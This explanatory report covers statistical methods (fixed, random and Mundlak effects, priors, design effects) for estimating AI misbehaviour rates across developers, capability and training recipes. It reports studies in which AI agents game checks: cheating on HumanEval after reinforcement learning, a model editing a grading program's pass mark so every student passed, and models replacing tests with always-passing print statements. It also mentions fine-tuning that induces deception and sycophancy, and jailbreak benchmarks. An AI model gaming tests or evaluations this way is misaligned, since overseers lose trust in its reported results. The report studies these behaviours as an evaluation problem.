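Some of the cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Over the whole training, the rate rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an increase of about 3 in log-odds for both. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning, an increase of 1.9 in log-odds. These rates count only solutions that passed the visible tests, and an AI monitor decided which ones cheated, so they are not directly comparable with Thaman's.

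Fine-tuned models can also differ in the kind of misbehaviour they show. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with the same settings, on 13 datasets that tend to cause misbehaviour outside their own subject. It then measured eight behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ widely in which behaviours they showed. Fine-tuning on matched harmless answers had almost no effect, so the content of the answers caused the change. But each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

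A regression can allow for different responses to the same training by giving each family its own recipe effect:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × x + d + f + (c + h) × z + m

Here *z* is 1 if the model had the training and 0 if it did not, *c* is the average effect and *h* is the family's deviation from it. Suppose *c* is 2 and *h* has a standard deviation of 1.5, both invented numbers. If a model from a new family has a 1% rate without the training, the average effect would raise it to 7%, with a 95% range for that family of 0.4% to 59%. Testing one sibling pair from the new family could narrow this range much more than more runs of models from other families.

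### Size within a family

Another comparison is between models of different sizes in the same family, which the developer probably trained in similar ways. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, pressured models to meet performance targets in 40 scenarios. Each scenario had one prompt that demanded the result and another that only encouraged it. A panel of AI judges decided whether the model had intentionally broken an ethical, legal or safety rule to meet the target.

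| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 20B, 28.8% | 120B, 36.2% | 10 runs | 4 runs |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.6 | 27B, 43.8% | Max-Preview, 28.8% | 1 run | 13 runs |

The last two columns count the runs in which moving to the larger model changed the verdict.

In one scenario, the agent had to grade students under a fixed policy, with a target pass rate of 85%. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the evaluation and got 71%. The larger one read the program's code, found it could change the pass mark, and tried different values until every student passed. In a medical scenario, the smaller Qwen model left out an abdominal scan to stay within a cost target. The larger one included the scan because the patient's symptoms could need surgery, and accepted the poor cost rating.

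Only the Qwen change is clear on its own. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as Qwen's 13 to 1 would occur about 0.2% of the time, compared with 18% for gpt-oss's 10 to 4. The evidence that the two families differ is much stronger than the evidence that gpt-oss gets worse with size. So large a difference between the two splits would occur by chance only about once in 700 times, although this calculation does not account for each scenario appearing twice.

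Li and colleagues assume that training methods are the same within each family, but they rule out using the benchmark for causal claims about training. The proprietary Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, for example, may use a different training recipe from the open 27B version. Comparing two sizes per family therefore cannot show whether a change in risk rate comes from capability or from an undisclosed difference in training.

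## Can capability, developer and recipe effects be told apart?

These effects can be only partly separated using the models that companies have released so far. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have newer training recipes, and most of the leading ones come from a few companies. When the risk rate differs between two groups of models, capability, developer and recipe usually differ too. The effects are then confounded, meaning that the apparent effect of one factor includes the effects of others that vary with it. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* declines to infer an effect of model size from published reward-hacking rates.

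*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) shows how easily developer and recipe effects can be confused. It tested 32 open models from 13 families against 56 jailbreak techniques. The three safest, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, all reason before they answer, and the paper concludes that built-in reasoning makes models much safer. But two of the three are from OpenAI, whose other safety training could explain much of the result. Harmful answers also became slightly more common when Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on in four Qwen3 models.

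Family labels can also hide a recipe effect. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which models capability scores, treats the Yi-1.5 base and chat models as two families. The chat family is better at following instructions, but the chat models are fine-tuned versions of the base models, so this "family" difference is an effect of training.

### Two developers, two slopes

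In this invented example, developer B's models are all more capable than developer A's:

| Model | Capability | Log-odds | Risk rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| A2 | 2 | −4.2 | 1.5% |
| A3 | 3 | −4.4 | 1.2% |
| B1 | 4 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| B2 | 5 | −2.7 | 6.3% |
| B3 | 6 | −2.9 | 5.2% |

Within each developer, models get safer as they get more capable, with a slope of −0.2. Risk seems to rise with capability only when a single line is fitted through all six models, which gives a slope of +0.34.

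The pooled slope is positive because it mixes the slope between developers with the slope within them. The average model from A has capability 2 and log-odds −4.2, and the average model from B has capability 5 and log-odds −2.7, so the slope between developers is 1.5/3 = +0.5. In general, the pooled slope is an average of the between-group and within-group slopes, each weighted by its share of the variation in the predictor (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2018, *Fixed and random effects models*). Here 77% of the variation in capability is between developers, so the pooled slope is 0.77 × 0.5 + 0.23 × (−0.2) = +0.34.

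Bell and colleagues also mention that richer American states tend to vote Democratic, although richer voters within a state tend to vote Republican.

The choice of slope also changes the developer effects and the forecasts. With a slope of −0.2, B's models are 2.1 above A's in log-odds of misbehaviour at equal capability, or about eight times the odds. With a slope of +0.34, the gap is only 0.48. If B's next model has capability 7, its predicted rate is 4.3% with the within-developer slope and 9.4% with the pooled slope.

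### What an ordinary random-effects model does

A random effect for each developer does not fully solve the problem, because an ordinary random-effects model assumes that developer effects are unrelated to capability. Bai, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparing multilevel and fixed effect approaches in the generalized linear model setting* that this assumption contradicts a main reason for including group effects, which is to account for group differences related to the predictor.

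The assumption is false in the example because the developer with the more capable models also has the higher risk. The regression shrinks both developer effects towards zero, so the capability slope accounts for some of the difference that they no longer explain.

The six invented points lie exactly on two lines, and with no noise at all the regression would recover −0.2. Suppose instead that each log-odds has a noise variance of 0.5, from the model's own deviation and the limited number of runs. According to Bell and colleagues, the estimated slope is then an average of the two slopes weighted by their precision, which is one divided by the squared standard error:

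- precision of the within-developer slope = 4/0.5 = 8
- precision of the between-developer slope = 4.5/(σd² + 0.5/3)

The 4 is the sum of squared distances between each model's capability and its developer's average. The 4.5 is the same sum for the two developer averages around their midpoint. The result depends on the developer spread σd:

| Developer spread σd | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | +0.34 |
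| 0.6 | +0.16 |
| 1.5 | −0.07 |
| Unlimited (fixed effects) | −0.20 |

Two developers that are 2.1 apart have a standard deviation of about 1.5. Even with that standard deviation, the slope is only −0.07, and with one of 0.6, the slope has the wrong sign for both companies. A prior that keeps the standard deviation small, such as the half-normal with a scale of 0.1 in HiBayES, would give a slope close to +0.34. So a prior on the developer effects can also reverse the estimated effect of capability.

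More runs help only a little. With unlimited runs for every model, the noise variance might fall to 0.25, and with a spread of 0.6 the slope would still be +0.07. More models per developer help more, but ten models at each of the six capability levels would still give a slope of −0.11.

### Separate slopes within and between developers

The usual remedy goes back to Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*. The regression gets two capability terms instead of one:

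log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bW × (x − x̄) + bB × x̄ + d + other effects

Here *x̄* is the average capability of the developer's models. The coefficient bW is the slope within developers (−0.2 in the example), and bB is the slope between developer averages (+0.5).

Mundlak's own version is equivalent. It keeps *x* as it is and adds *x̄* as a second predictor, whose coefficient is bB − bW, or 0.7 here. A post by Stata, a statistics software company, shows how to use that coefficient as a test. If it is zero, the group effects are unrelated to the predictor and the ordinary model is fine. Bell and colleagues note that the ordinary model is then also more precise, because it uses variation both within and between groups.

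The test is weak with few models. With the noise variance of 0.5 and a developer spread of 0.6, the difference of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.5, so it would not be statistically significant. An analyst who then went back to a single slope would get +0.16. Keeping both terms is safer unless there is good evidence that the slopes are equal.

The coefficient of 0.7 could reflect worse safety training at Company B, so it should not be read as the effect of raising a company's average capability. Bell and colleagues treat group averages as proxies for such unmeasured features. A regression with family effects also needs family averages, because capability can be related to those effects in the same way.

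### The case for fixed effects

An alternative is to give each developer a fixed effect, so that the capability slope comes only from comparisons within developers. Economists often explain the reason with an example about farms, which appears in a class note from CEMFI, a graduate school in Madrid. A farmer decides how much labour to use based on the quality of the soil, which the analyst can't see. In a simple regression, the estimated effect of labour therefore includes some of the effect of good soil. Comparing each farm with itself in another year removes the effect of the soil. Developer fixed effects remove the effect of a company's lasting safety practices from a risk regression in the same way.

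*Fixed Effects Models Versus Mixed Effects Models for Clustered Data* (McNeish and Kelley, 2019) describes rigid preferences within fields, with psychology, medicine and education generally using random effects. Many researchers who use random effects do not check the assumption behind them, and violating it can bias their estimates. Bai and colleagues cite a review of articles in leading social science journals, where only one of the 24 education articles in which this bias could matter addressed it.

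*Explaining Fixed Effects* (Bell and Jones, 2014) argues that a random-effects model with Mundlak's extra term can do everything fixed effects can and more. In an ordinary linear regression, it gives the same within-group slope as fixed effects. It also estimates the spread between groups and can make predictions for a new group.

Fixed effects and the random-effects model with group averages no longer match exactly in a regression on log-odds. Bai and colleagues find that neither fully removes the bias, but the random-effects model tends to have less of it. Fixed effects need a separate coefficient for every group, and in logistic regression the resulting bias disappears only as each group gets larger, not as the number of groups grows. For standard errors, Bai and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, but this works best with many groups, and a risk regression may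 have only seven or twelve developers.

The choice hardly matters in some datasets. A blog post by The Incidental Economist summarises a rule from the political scientists Clark and Linzer: when most of the variation in the predictor is within groups, the two methods differ only if the predictor and the group effects are extremely highly correlated. The two invented developers are the opposite case, but real panels may be closer to the situation the rule describes, since OpenAI and Google, for example, release small and large models side by side.

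For a risk regression, Mundlak's version seems the better default, with a fixed-effects fit as a check. Bell and colleagues accept fixed effects when there are too few groups to estimate how slopes vary, which could well be true here. But if slopes differ between developers, a single within-developer slope can look more precise than it is, and the mixed signs within companies in Wang and colleagues' audit are a warning that they may differ. Bell and colleagues describe a reanalysis of a well-known study of public debt and economic growth, in which letting the slope vary by country left the estimate at −0.021 but tripled its standard error from 0.003 to 0.009.

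### Prediction and causation

A within-developer slope may still differ from the effect of capability. Both remedies remove only constant differences between developers, and companies change their training from one release to the next. Suppose each release adds one unit of capability, which raises the log-odds by 0.3, and better safety training, which lowers them by 0.5. The within-developer slope would be −0.2, even though capability itself makes the models riskier.

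The slope of −0.2 is still right for forecasting as long as the company keeps improving its safety training at the same pace, but not for deciding whether to train a more capable model without improving safety training.

A predictor can also be useful when its causal role is unclear. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether scores on commonsense exams predict how well models do on other tasks. For some tasks, the scores improved predictions for model families left out of the fit, but no correlation remained significant after adjusting for size, family and other benchmark scores. That test had limited power. The scores may have been useful partly because they tracked general capability.

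The capability measure may reflect something other than capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found that some statistical factors meant to represent capabilities looked like proxies for model size. The slope on such a factor could include the effects of anything else that varies with size.

### Capability as a result of training

A causal diagram makes clear which factors to adjust for. It has an arrow from each cause to each thing it affects:

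- from the developer to the base model, the recipe and the risk rate
- from the release date to the base model and the recipe
- from the base model to capability and the risk rate
- from the recipe to capability and the risk rate
- from capability to the risk rate

The training recipe can affect the risk rate in two ways. Reinforcement learning, for example, might directly teach a model to pursue a high score, and it might also make the model more capable and so better at finding loopholes. In the second case capability is a mediator, meaning that part of the recipe's effect on the risk rate passes through it.

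Suppose that reinforcement learning directly adds 0.9 to the log-odds and also raises capability by two units, each of which adds 0.3. Its total effect is 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.5, but a regression that adjusts for capability gives a recipe coefficient of 0.9. For a model with a starting risk rate of 1%, the total effect raises the rate to 4.3%, while using the coefficient alone gives 2.4%.

Both effects are correct, but they are useful for different questions. A company deciding whether to use reinforcement learning needs the total effect of 1.5. The direct effect of 0.9 is more relevant to Thaman's question of whether reinforcement learning increases reward hacking or is merely correlated with other changes, such as capability. The split doesn't change a forecast, because the regression adds 0.9 for the recipe and 0.6 for the higher capability, which sum to 1.5, and still predicts 4.3%.

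Adjusting for the released model's capability can also introduce bias. Two models might reach the same capability score, one through reinforcement learning and the other by starting from a stronger base model. If stronger base models are also better at finding loopholes in ways the score does not capture, the comparison will make reinforcement learning look safer than it is. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, warn that more adjustment is not automatically better and that variables should be chosen for their causal role.

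To estimate the total effect, an analyst should therefore adjust for the base model's capability before the recipe was applied, and leave out the finished model's capability. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) also treats the base model as a common confounder, though it studies how capabilities affect each other. Matched siblings share a base model, so comparing them makes this adjustment automatically. The raw difference in their log-odds estimates the total effect of the difference in training, while the recipe coefficient in a regression that includes the finished model's capability estimates the direct effect.

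Training can also raise a measured risk rate by making a model less capable. A fine-tuned model may give more false answers because it has forgotten the facts, even if it is no more inclined to mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared models trained on harmful answers with models trained similarly on harmless ones, whose capability changed by a comparable amount. On behaviours scored against a reference answer, misalignment rose by 0.261 on average after training on harmful answers and fell by 0.023 after training on harmless ones. Loss of capability therefore can't account for most of the increase.

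### What the data cannot identify

Some effects could not be separated even with unlimited test runs. The simplest case is a recipe that only one developer uses, and uses for all its models. The developer effect *d* and the recipe effect *r* then always appear together, so the data show only their sum.

Suppose company C has such a recipe and its models are 1.2 above expectation in log-odds. With the earlier invented standard deviations of 0.6 for developers and 0.3 for recipes, the regression splits the 1.2 in proportion to the variances, 0.36 and 0.09, giving 0.96 to the developer and 0.24 to the recipe. If the analyst sets the standard deviation for recipes to 1 instead, the recipe gets 0.88. If the recipe has a fixed effect with no prior and developers have random effects, the recipe gets all 1.2.

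These versions fit C's results equally well, so testing more of C's models cannot show which is right. But they give different forecasts if another company adopts the recipe. A recipe effect of 0.24 would raise a model's risk rate from 5% to 6.3%, while an effect of 0.88 would raise it to 11.3%. In a case like this, an analyst should report the sum for C and say that the prior determined the split.

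The two-developer example has a similar problem. A's models have capabilities from 1 to 3 and B's from 4 to 6, so the two ranges do not overlap. The gap of 2.1 depends on extending each company's line into a range where it has no models. The six points would fit equally well if the companies did not differ and any model became much riskier between capability 3 and 4, perhaps because it could then find the loophole. Telling which explanation is right would require a more capable model from A or a less capable one from B.

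Extra assumptions can sometimes identify an effect that the data alone cannot. *Panel Data and Unobservable Individual Effects* (Hausman and Taylor, 1981) controls for hidden effects by assuming certain variables are unrelated to them. Such an assumption would be hard to defend for AI companies, since the same people often decide on model size, training data and safety work.

### Pooling does not remove a shared bias

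If each company's data may be biased, it is tempting to hope that the biases cancel out when a hierarchical regression combines them. García Meixide and Ríos Insua show why this need not happen. Each estimate is the true effect plus its own bias, so the difference between two estimates is

(θ + b₁) − (θ + b₂) = b₁ − b₂

where θ is the true effect and b₁ and b₂ are the biases. If both biases are the same, they cancel from the difference, and the comparison gives no sign of them.

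Suppose five companies each provide a pair of sibling models, and the estimated effects of reinforcement learning are 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. Each true effect is 1.0, but the AI judge is more likely to flag the longer records that reasoning models produce, which adds about 0.5 to the estimates. Partial pooling would pull all five estimates towards 1.5. Because the estimates are so close together, it would also give a small spread between companies and a narrow interval around the wrong value.

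Evidence that doesn't share the bias can reveal it. For example, one company might rescore its own pair with a program that checks which files the agent changed, and find that the effect falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The analyst should use this result to estimate the judge's bias and, if possible, have the other companies rescore their runs too. Adding it to the regression as a sixth estimate would be a mistake, since a simple average of all six would still be 1.42.

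Weighting estimates by their precision can give a misleading average even when no estimate is biased. García Meixide and Ríos Insua give the example of two equally common groups of patients, one with a treatment effect of 0 and the other with an effect of 2, so the average effect is 1. If the estimates have variances of 0.01 and 1, the usual precision weights give a combined effect of about 0.02. A regression that gives most weight to the developers with the most test runs could misjudge the average effect across developers in the same way.

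### Data that would separate the effects

The most useful data would come from the same recipe applied to base models from several companies, with an untreated sibling for each. For company C above, suppose other companies tried its recipe and published sibling pairs, and that the recipe raised the log-odds by 0.3 on average. Assume that each pair's difference has a variance of 0.5 because individual models vary. The estimated recipe effect would then be:

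| Data | Recipe standard deviation of 0.3 | Recipe standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Company C's models only | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Plus one sibling pair | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Plus ten sibling pairs | 0.28 | 0.39 |

With ten pairs, the choice of prior matters much less.

*LeakScale* (2026) measures how much a model gains from having seen benchmark material in training, but its design could also be used to tell these effects apart. It trained two versions of each of two base models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma 4 31B, on complementary halves of the material, with the same number of target training examples for every version. For every group of test questions, one version had seen the relevant material and the other had not, so subtracting their scores cancelled out the base model's own ability. A risk study could do the same by training one copy of each base model on tasks with a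 loophole and another copy on the same tasks with the loophole closed.

Checkpoints saved at intervals during training can show how capability and risk change together. *From Rebound to Remedy* applied the same reinforcement learning to Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems, and let both models edit the tests. In about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but still failed them. They then tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25. After that they went back to cheating, this time by replacing the tests with print statements that always passed. Both models followed this pattern in all five repeats. A checkpoint from step 20 would therefore make the recipe look much safer than a later one from the same run.

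The experiment also suggests how capability and recipe interact. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, went back to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models returned to cheating sooner. In this setting, greater ability seems to reduce cheating because the model can earn its reward honestly. To represent this, a regression would need an interaction term between recipe and capability relative to task difficulty.

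Companies could also assign recipes to base models at random. *Fixed Effects and the Generalized Mundlak Estimator* (2018) notes that if treatment is completely random, a fixed-effects estimate is consistent even when the outcome is not a linear function of the predictors. Random assignment would break the links from developer and release date to recipe. Statistical adjustment of data from existing releases can't guarantee this.

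## How much can be learned from ten to forty models?

A few dozen models are enough to roughly estimate the average risk rate and its slope on capability, but not to estimate well how much developers vary, because the models come from only a handful of developers. Testing the same models more often does little to improve the estimate of developer variation.

### Runs, models and developers

A risk dataset has three sample sizes, and each limits something different:

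- The number of runs per model limits how precisely an evaluator can measure that model's own rate.
- The number of models limits what the regression can learn about the capability slope and about differences between individual models.
- The number of developers limits the estimate of the developer spread σd, and so any forecast for a company that isn't in the data.

Luettgau and colleagues' claim that HiBayES works with fewer than 20 data points refers to the data in each evaluation, not the number of groups.

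Suppose that J developers have k models each, and that each model's observed log-odds have sampling variance *v*. The variance between the developers' averages is then, on average,

σd² + (σm² + v) / k

An analyst estimates σd² by subtracting the second part from the observed variance. The standard error of the result is roughly

(σd² + (σm² + v) / k) × √(2 / (J − 1))

More runs reduce only *v*. With the earlier invented spreads of 0.6 for developers and 0.5 for models, and a risk rate of 5%, the true σd² is 0.36 and its standard error is:

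| Data | Total runs | Standard error of σd² |
|---|---|---|
| 12 developers, 40 models, 40 runs each | 1,600 | 0.25 |
| 12 developers, 40 models, 400 runs each | 16,000 | 0.19 |
| 12 developers, 40 models, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.19 |
| 12 developers, 80 models, 40 runs each | 3,200 | 0.20 |
| 24 developers, 80 models, 40 runs each | 3,200 | 0.17 |

Going from 40 to 400 runs helps somewhat, because a 5% rate produces only about two bad runs in 40. Beyond 400, more runs make almost no difference. Doubling the number of developers helps more than unlimited runs of the same models, but an evaluator can't create more developers.

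### The uncertainty of the developer spread

Even perfect measurement would leave σd uncertain. Suppose an evaluator knew the exact effects of J developers, and that the standard deviation of those effects was *s*. If developer effects follow a normal distribution, (J − 1)s²/σd² follows a chi-square distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of J − 1 squared standard normal values. With four developers, this quantity lies between 0.216 and 9.35 in 95% of samples:

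0.216 < 3s² / σd² < 9.35

Solving for σd gives

s × √(3 / 9.35) < σd < s × √(3 / 0.216)

so the 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. The same calculation for other numbers of developers gives:

| Developers | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 × s | 3.7 × s |
| 7 | 0.64 × s | 2.2 × s |
| 12 | 0.71 × s | 1.7 × s |
| 30 | 0.80 × s | 1.3 × s |

Wang and colleagues compared seven organisations. With only seven, the rough σd of 0.8 for misalignment derived from their audit would have an interval of at least 0.5 to 1.8, and any error in the measurements or in the conversion from ranks would widen it.

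If the estimate of σd from four developers is 0.6, the true value could be anywhere from 0.34 to 2.2. When the average rate is 5%, a new developer one standard deviation worse than average would have a rate of 7% if σd is 0.34 and 33% if it is 2.2.

This uncertainty is about companies outside the data, since in this ideal case the evaluator would know the spread among the four tested companies exactly. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, calls this spread the finite-population standard deviation and recommends looking at it when there are few groups. The forecast for a new release from one of the four companies depends mostly on that company's own effect, and σd matters mainly by affecting how much the estimate of that effect is shrunk. For a release from a fifth company, the forecast depends directly on σd.

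### How many independent models are 40 models worth?

Models from one developer are partly repeats of each other, so 40 related models give less information about the average risk rate than 40 unrelated ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. McNeish (2015), in *Modeling Clustered Data with Few Clusters*, gives the formula

design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × ρ

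where ρ is the correlation between two members of the same group. With 40 models from 12 developers, the average group size is 3.33. If the correlation is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 2.33 × 0.4 = 1.93, and the effective sample size is 40/1.93, or about 21. A correlation of 0.4 is close to what the earlier invented spreads imply, since developers account for 0.36 of a total variance of 0.86.

The equivalent number of independent models changes to 27 if the correlation is 0.2 and to 17 if it is 0.6. Each additional model from the same developers adds less information. With a correlation of 0.4, 12 developers can provide at most as much information as 12/0.4 = 30 independent models, however many models they release, and four developers can provide at most as much as ten.

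Uneven groups reduce precision further. If four companies have seven models each, four have two and four have one, the total is still 40, but a simple average is only as precise as one from about 14 independent models. Giving less weight to each model from a large group raises that equivalent number to 18.

Some researchers ignore grouping when the design effect is below 2, as it is here. Lai and Kwok (2015) tested this rule with simulated data in *Examining the Rule of Thumb of Not Using Multilevel Modeling*. They advise against it when groups have fewer than ten members or when the researcher cares about group-level predictors. A risk dataset has about three models per developer, so the rule does not apply.

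The figure of 21 applies only to the average rate. When two models from one company are compared, the developer effect cancels, so the variance of the difference is 60% of what it would be for unrelated models. But a predictor that describes the company, such as whether it publishes a safety policy, has just 12 data points.

For a risk regression, the analyst should measure the correlation between models that remains after accounting for the test item and the models' capability. Raw agreement is a poor substitute because models also agree when they are all right. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five language models vote on each package. The variance in the number of yes votes was about 3.1 times what independent votes would produce, so the paper estimates a correlation of about 0.52 and counts the five models as roughly 1.6 independent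 evaluations. By the same method, five perfect models would count as one, since they would always vote the same way.

The correlation also depends on what the test measures. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) makes this point about companies that test several private variants and publish the best score. Models fine-tuned from the same base fail on largely the same questions, but outsiders can't observe how strongly the hidden variants are correlated. The paper therefore gives its answer as a curve over possible correlations instead of a single number. It would be sensible to report the effective size of a risk dataset the same way.

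With so few independent models, apparent patterns can easily disappear as a panel grows, as one did in Wang and colleagues' audit.

### When the estimated spread is zero

Software that fits σd without a prior gives an estimate of exactly zero when the developers' averages vary no more than they would from noise alone. Subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance then leaves zero or a negative number.

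Suppose the true σd is 0.6 and each developer's average has a standard error of 0.4. The estimate of σd will be zero about 18% of the time with four developers, and less than 2% of the time with 12.

McNeish found similar figures in simulations of pupils grouped into classes. With four classes of 7 to 14 pupils, 42% of fits were degenerate under ordinary maximum likelihood and 24% under restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method that adjusts for having estimated the coefficients. With 14 classes, the figures were 2% and 1%.

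In a risk regression, a zero would give an unknown company the same forecast as a well-tested one.

Statistical programs may also warn of a singular fit. This means that the best-fitting values lie at the limit of their possible range, with a spread of zero or a correlation of exactly +1 or −1 between two random effects. It usually happens because the regression has more terms than the data can support.

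Neither result is good evidence that developers are alike. If the four developers' averages varied exactly as much as expected from noise alone, the best estimate of σd would be zero, but the data would still be about half as likely under a σd of 0.6 as under zero. Gelman shows that the likelihood never falls to zero as the spread approaches zero, so the data can also never fully rule out identical groups.

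### Choosing a prior for a spread

A prior keeps the estimated spread between developers away from both zero and implausibly large values, but with few developers the estimate also depends heavily on the prior. Gelman's paper is the usual starting point for choosing a prior. Its example is a study of coaching for the SAT (an American university entrance exam) in eight schools, where the spread is the standard deviation of the coaching effect between schools.

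A uniform prior on the spread worked well there. The results supported any value up to about 20 points, with a small chance of a larger one. An inverse-gamma prior on the variance, then a common default because it was supposed to carry little information, did badly. It has a sharp peak at small values, and the estimated spread largely followed that peak.

When Gelman kept only three of the schools, the uniform prior failed too, because it allowed unrealistically large spreads. A half-Cauchy prior removed most of these values. It resembles the half-normal but has a much heavier tail, so strong data can still support a large spread. Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior, and using a half-Cauchy or similar prior when there are fewer than about five groups.

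Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue for the half-Cauchy as a default in place of the inverse-gamma. However, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found in simulations that the inverse-gamma generally gave shorter intervals than half-t priors, the family that includes the half-Cauchy, with similar coverage. The inverse-gamma's estimates of the spread were more biased in most settings.

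The scale of the prior matters as much as its shape. McNeish's simulations show this clearly. The table gives the typical error in the estimated variance between classes of 7 to 14 pupils:

| Method | 4 classes | 8 classes | 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −85% | −55% | −26% |
| Restricted maximum likelihood | −20% | −15% | −7% |
| Inverse-gamma prior | −50% | −40% | −12% |
| Uniform prior | +52% | +11% | +12% |
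| Half-Cauchy prior | +58% | −4% | −10% |

With four classes, the half-Cauchy prior did no better than the uniform prior, probably because its scale was 16 when the true standard deviation was about 1.3. A prior that wide hardly restricts the spread. The figures for the two likelihood methods exclude the degenerate fits, so those methods underestimated more than the figures show.

For spreads on the log-odds scale, *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) mentions half-normal priors with a scale of 0.5 or 1.0 and treats values above 2.3 as unlikely. That advice is for treatment effects in medical trials, where each trial has its own control group. Developer effects are differences in the rate itself, so they could easily vary more. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the spread for jailbreaks was roughly 1.3. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 puts the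 chance of a spread above that value at less than 1%, while a scale of 1.0 puts it at 19%. The wider prior therefore seems a better default for developers.

### A sensitivity check with four developers

In this invented example, a regression has adjusted for capability, and the typical models of four developers have these risk rates:

| Developer | Log-odds | Risk rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3.9 | 2.0% |
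| B | −3.3 | 3.6% |
| C | −2.8 | 5.7% |
| D | −2.0 | 11.9% |

Each log-odds value has a standard error of 0.4, roughly what three models with 90 runs each would give. The average is −3.0, or 4.7%. Refitting the developer effects with five priors on σd gives:

| Prior on σd | Median σd | 95% interval | Estimated rate for D | Chance that a fifth developer's rate exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.27 | 5% | under 0.1% |
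| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.09 to 1.1 | 8% | 2% |
| Half-normal, scale 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.16 to 1.8 | 9% | 5% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.15 to 2.3 | 9% | 6% |
| Uniform, no upper limit | 1.04 | 0.24 to 5.9 | 10% | 12% |

Under the narrowest prior, which Luettgau and colleagues use for several of their spreads, D's estimated rate is almost the same as the other developers'. Across the four wider priors, D's estimated rate ranges only from 8% to 10%, but the chance that a fifth developer's rate exceeds 20% varies sixfold. An evaluator could therefore publish the estimate for D with some confidence, but should give the forecast for a new company as a range and state which priors produced it.

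Data from only four groups can sometimes outweigh the prior on how much the groups differ. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) gives a medical example with four studies, three with effects between 0.5 and 0.8 and one near 2.0. Under a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5, the interval for the spread between studies excluded zero, and the estimates for individual studies hardly shrank toward the average. The paper also notes that an average effect is of debatable value when studies differ this much.

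### What the literature on few groups recommends

Under older rules of thumb, a hierarchical model needs more groups than there are major AI developers. McNeish's review lists recommendations of 20, 30 or 50 groups, and 100 if the spreads themselves are the main interest. But the blog post *Fitting multilevel models when the number of groups is small* (2019) links to earlier posts arguing that 20 groups are unnecessary, and that even two can be enough with an informative prior on the spread. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the rules are for analysts who want to estimate the spread from the data alone.

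An analyst who does not use a prior can apply small-sample corrections. The Kenward–Roger correction increases the standard errors and reduces the degrees of freedom to allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread. In McNeish's simulations with eight small classes, 95% intervals for a treatment given to whole classes contained the true effect 93% of the time with the correction and 88% with ordinary maximum likelihood. With four classes, the figures were 82% and 75%, so the correction was not enough. *Multilevel Analysis with Few Clusters* (Elff, Heisig and colleagues, 2020) also proposes improvements to likelihood-based methods for this problem.

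Generalised estimating equations, which fit a simple regression and adjust its standard errors for grouping, did much worse. With four classes and no small-sample correction, their 95% intervals for pupil-level predictors contained the true value only about half the time.

McNeish and Stapleton (2016), in *Modeling Clustered Data with Very Few Clusters*, compare 12 methods and conclude that fixed effects do quite well, while the results of Bayesian methods depend on the prior. This supports using developer fixed effects to estimate a capability slope or a recipe coefficient, but not to forecast a new developer's rate. However, McNeish's earlier simulations used continuous outcomes, which contain more information than counts of rare harmful behaviour.

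The choice of estimation method can matter even with 12 groups. McNeish fitted reading data from 203 children in 12 classrooms using several methods. The estimated variance between classrooms was 5.0 with maximum likelihood, 7.2 with restricted maximum likelihood and 9.6 with a uniform prior.

### A leaderboard with 4,000 entries

More models would not necessarily solve the problem. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed over 4,000 entries on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores open models on six benchmarks. Many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues sorted the entries into 119 architecture generations or, more coarsely, 54 families. If models within a family had a correlation of 0.4, the 54 families could provide no more information than 135 independent models, however many models each family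 contained.

Hardy and colleagues attributed 43% of the variance in scores to differences in benchmark difficulty, 8.6% to contributors, 4.2% to architecture and 1.9% to the type of post-training and deployment. In a Bayesian version of the analysis, they estimated the contributor share at between 3% and 13%.

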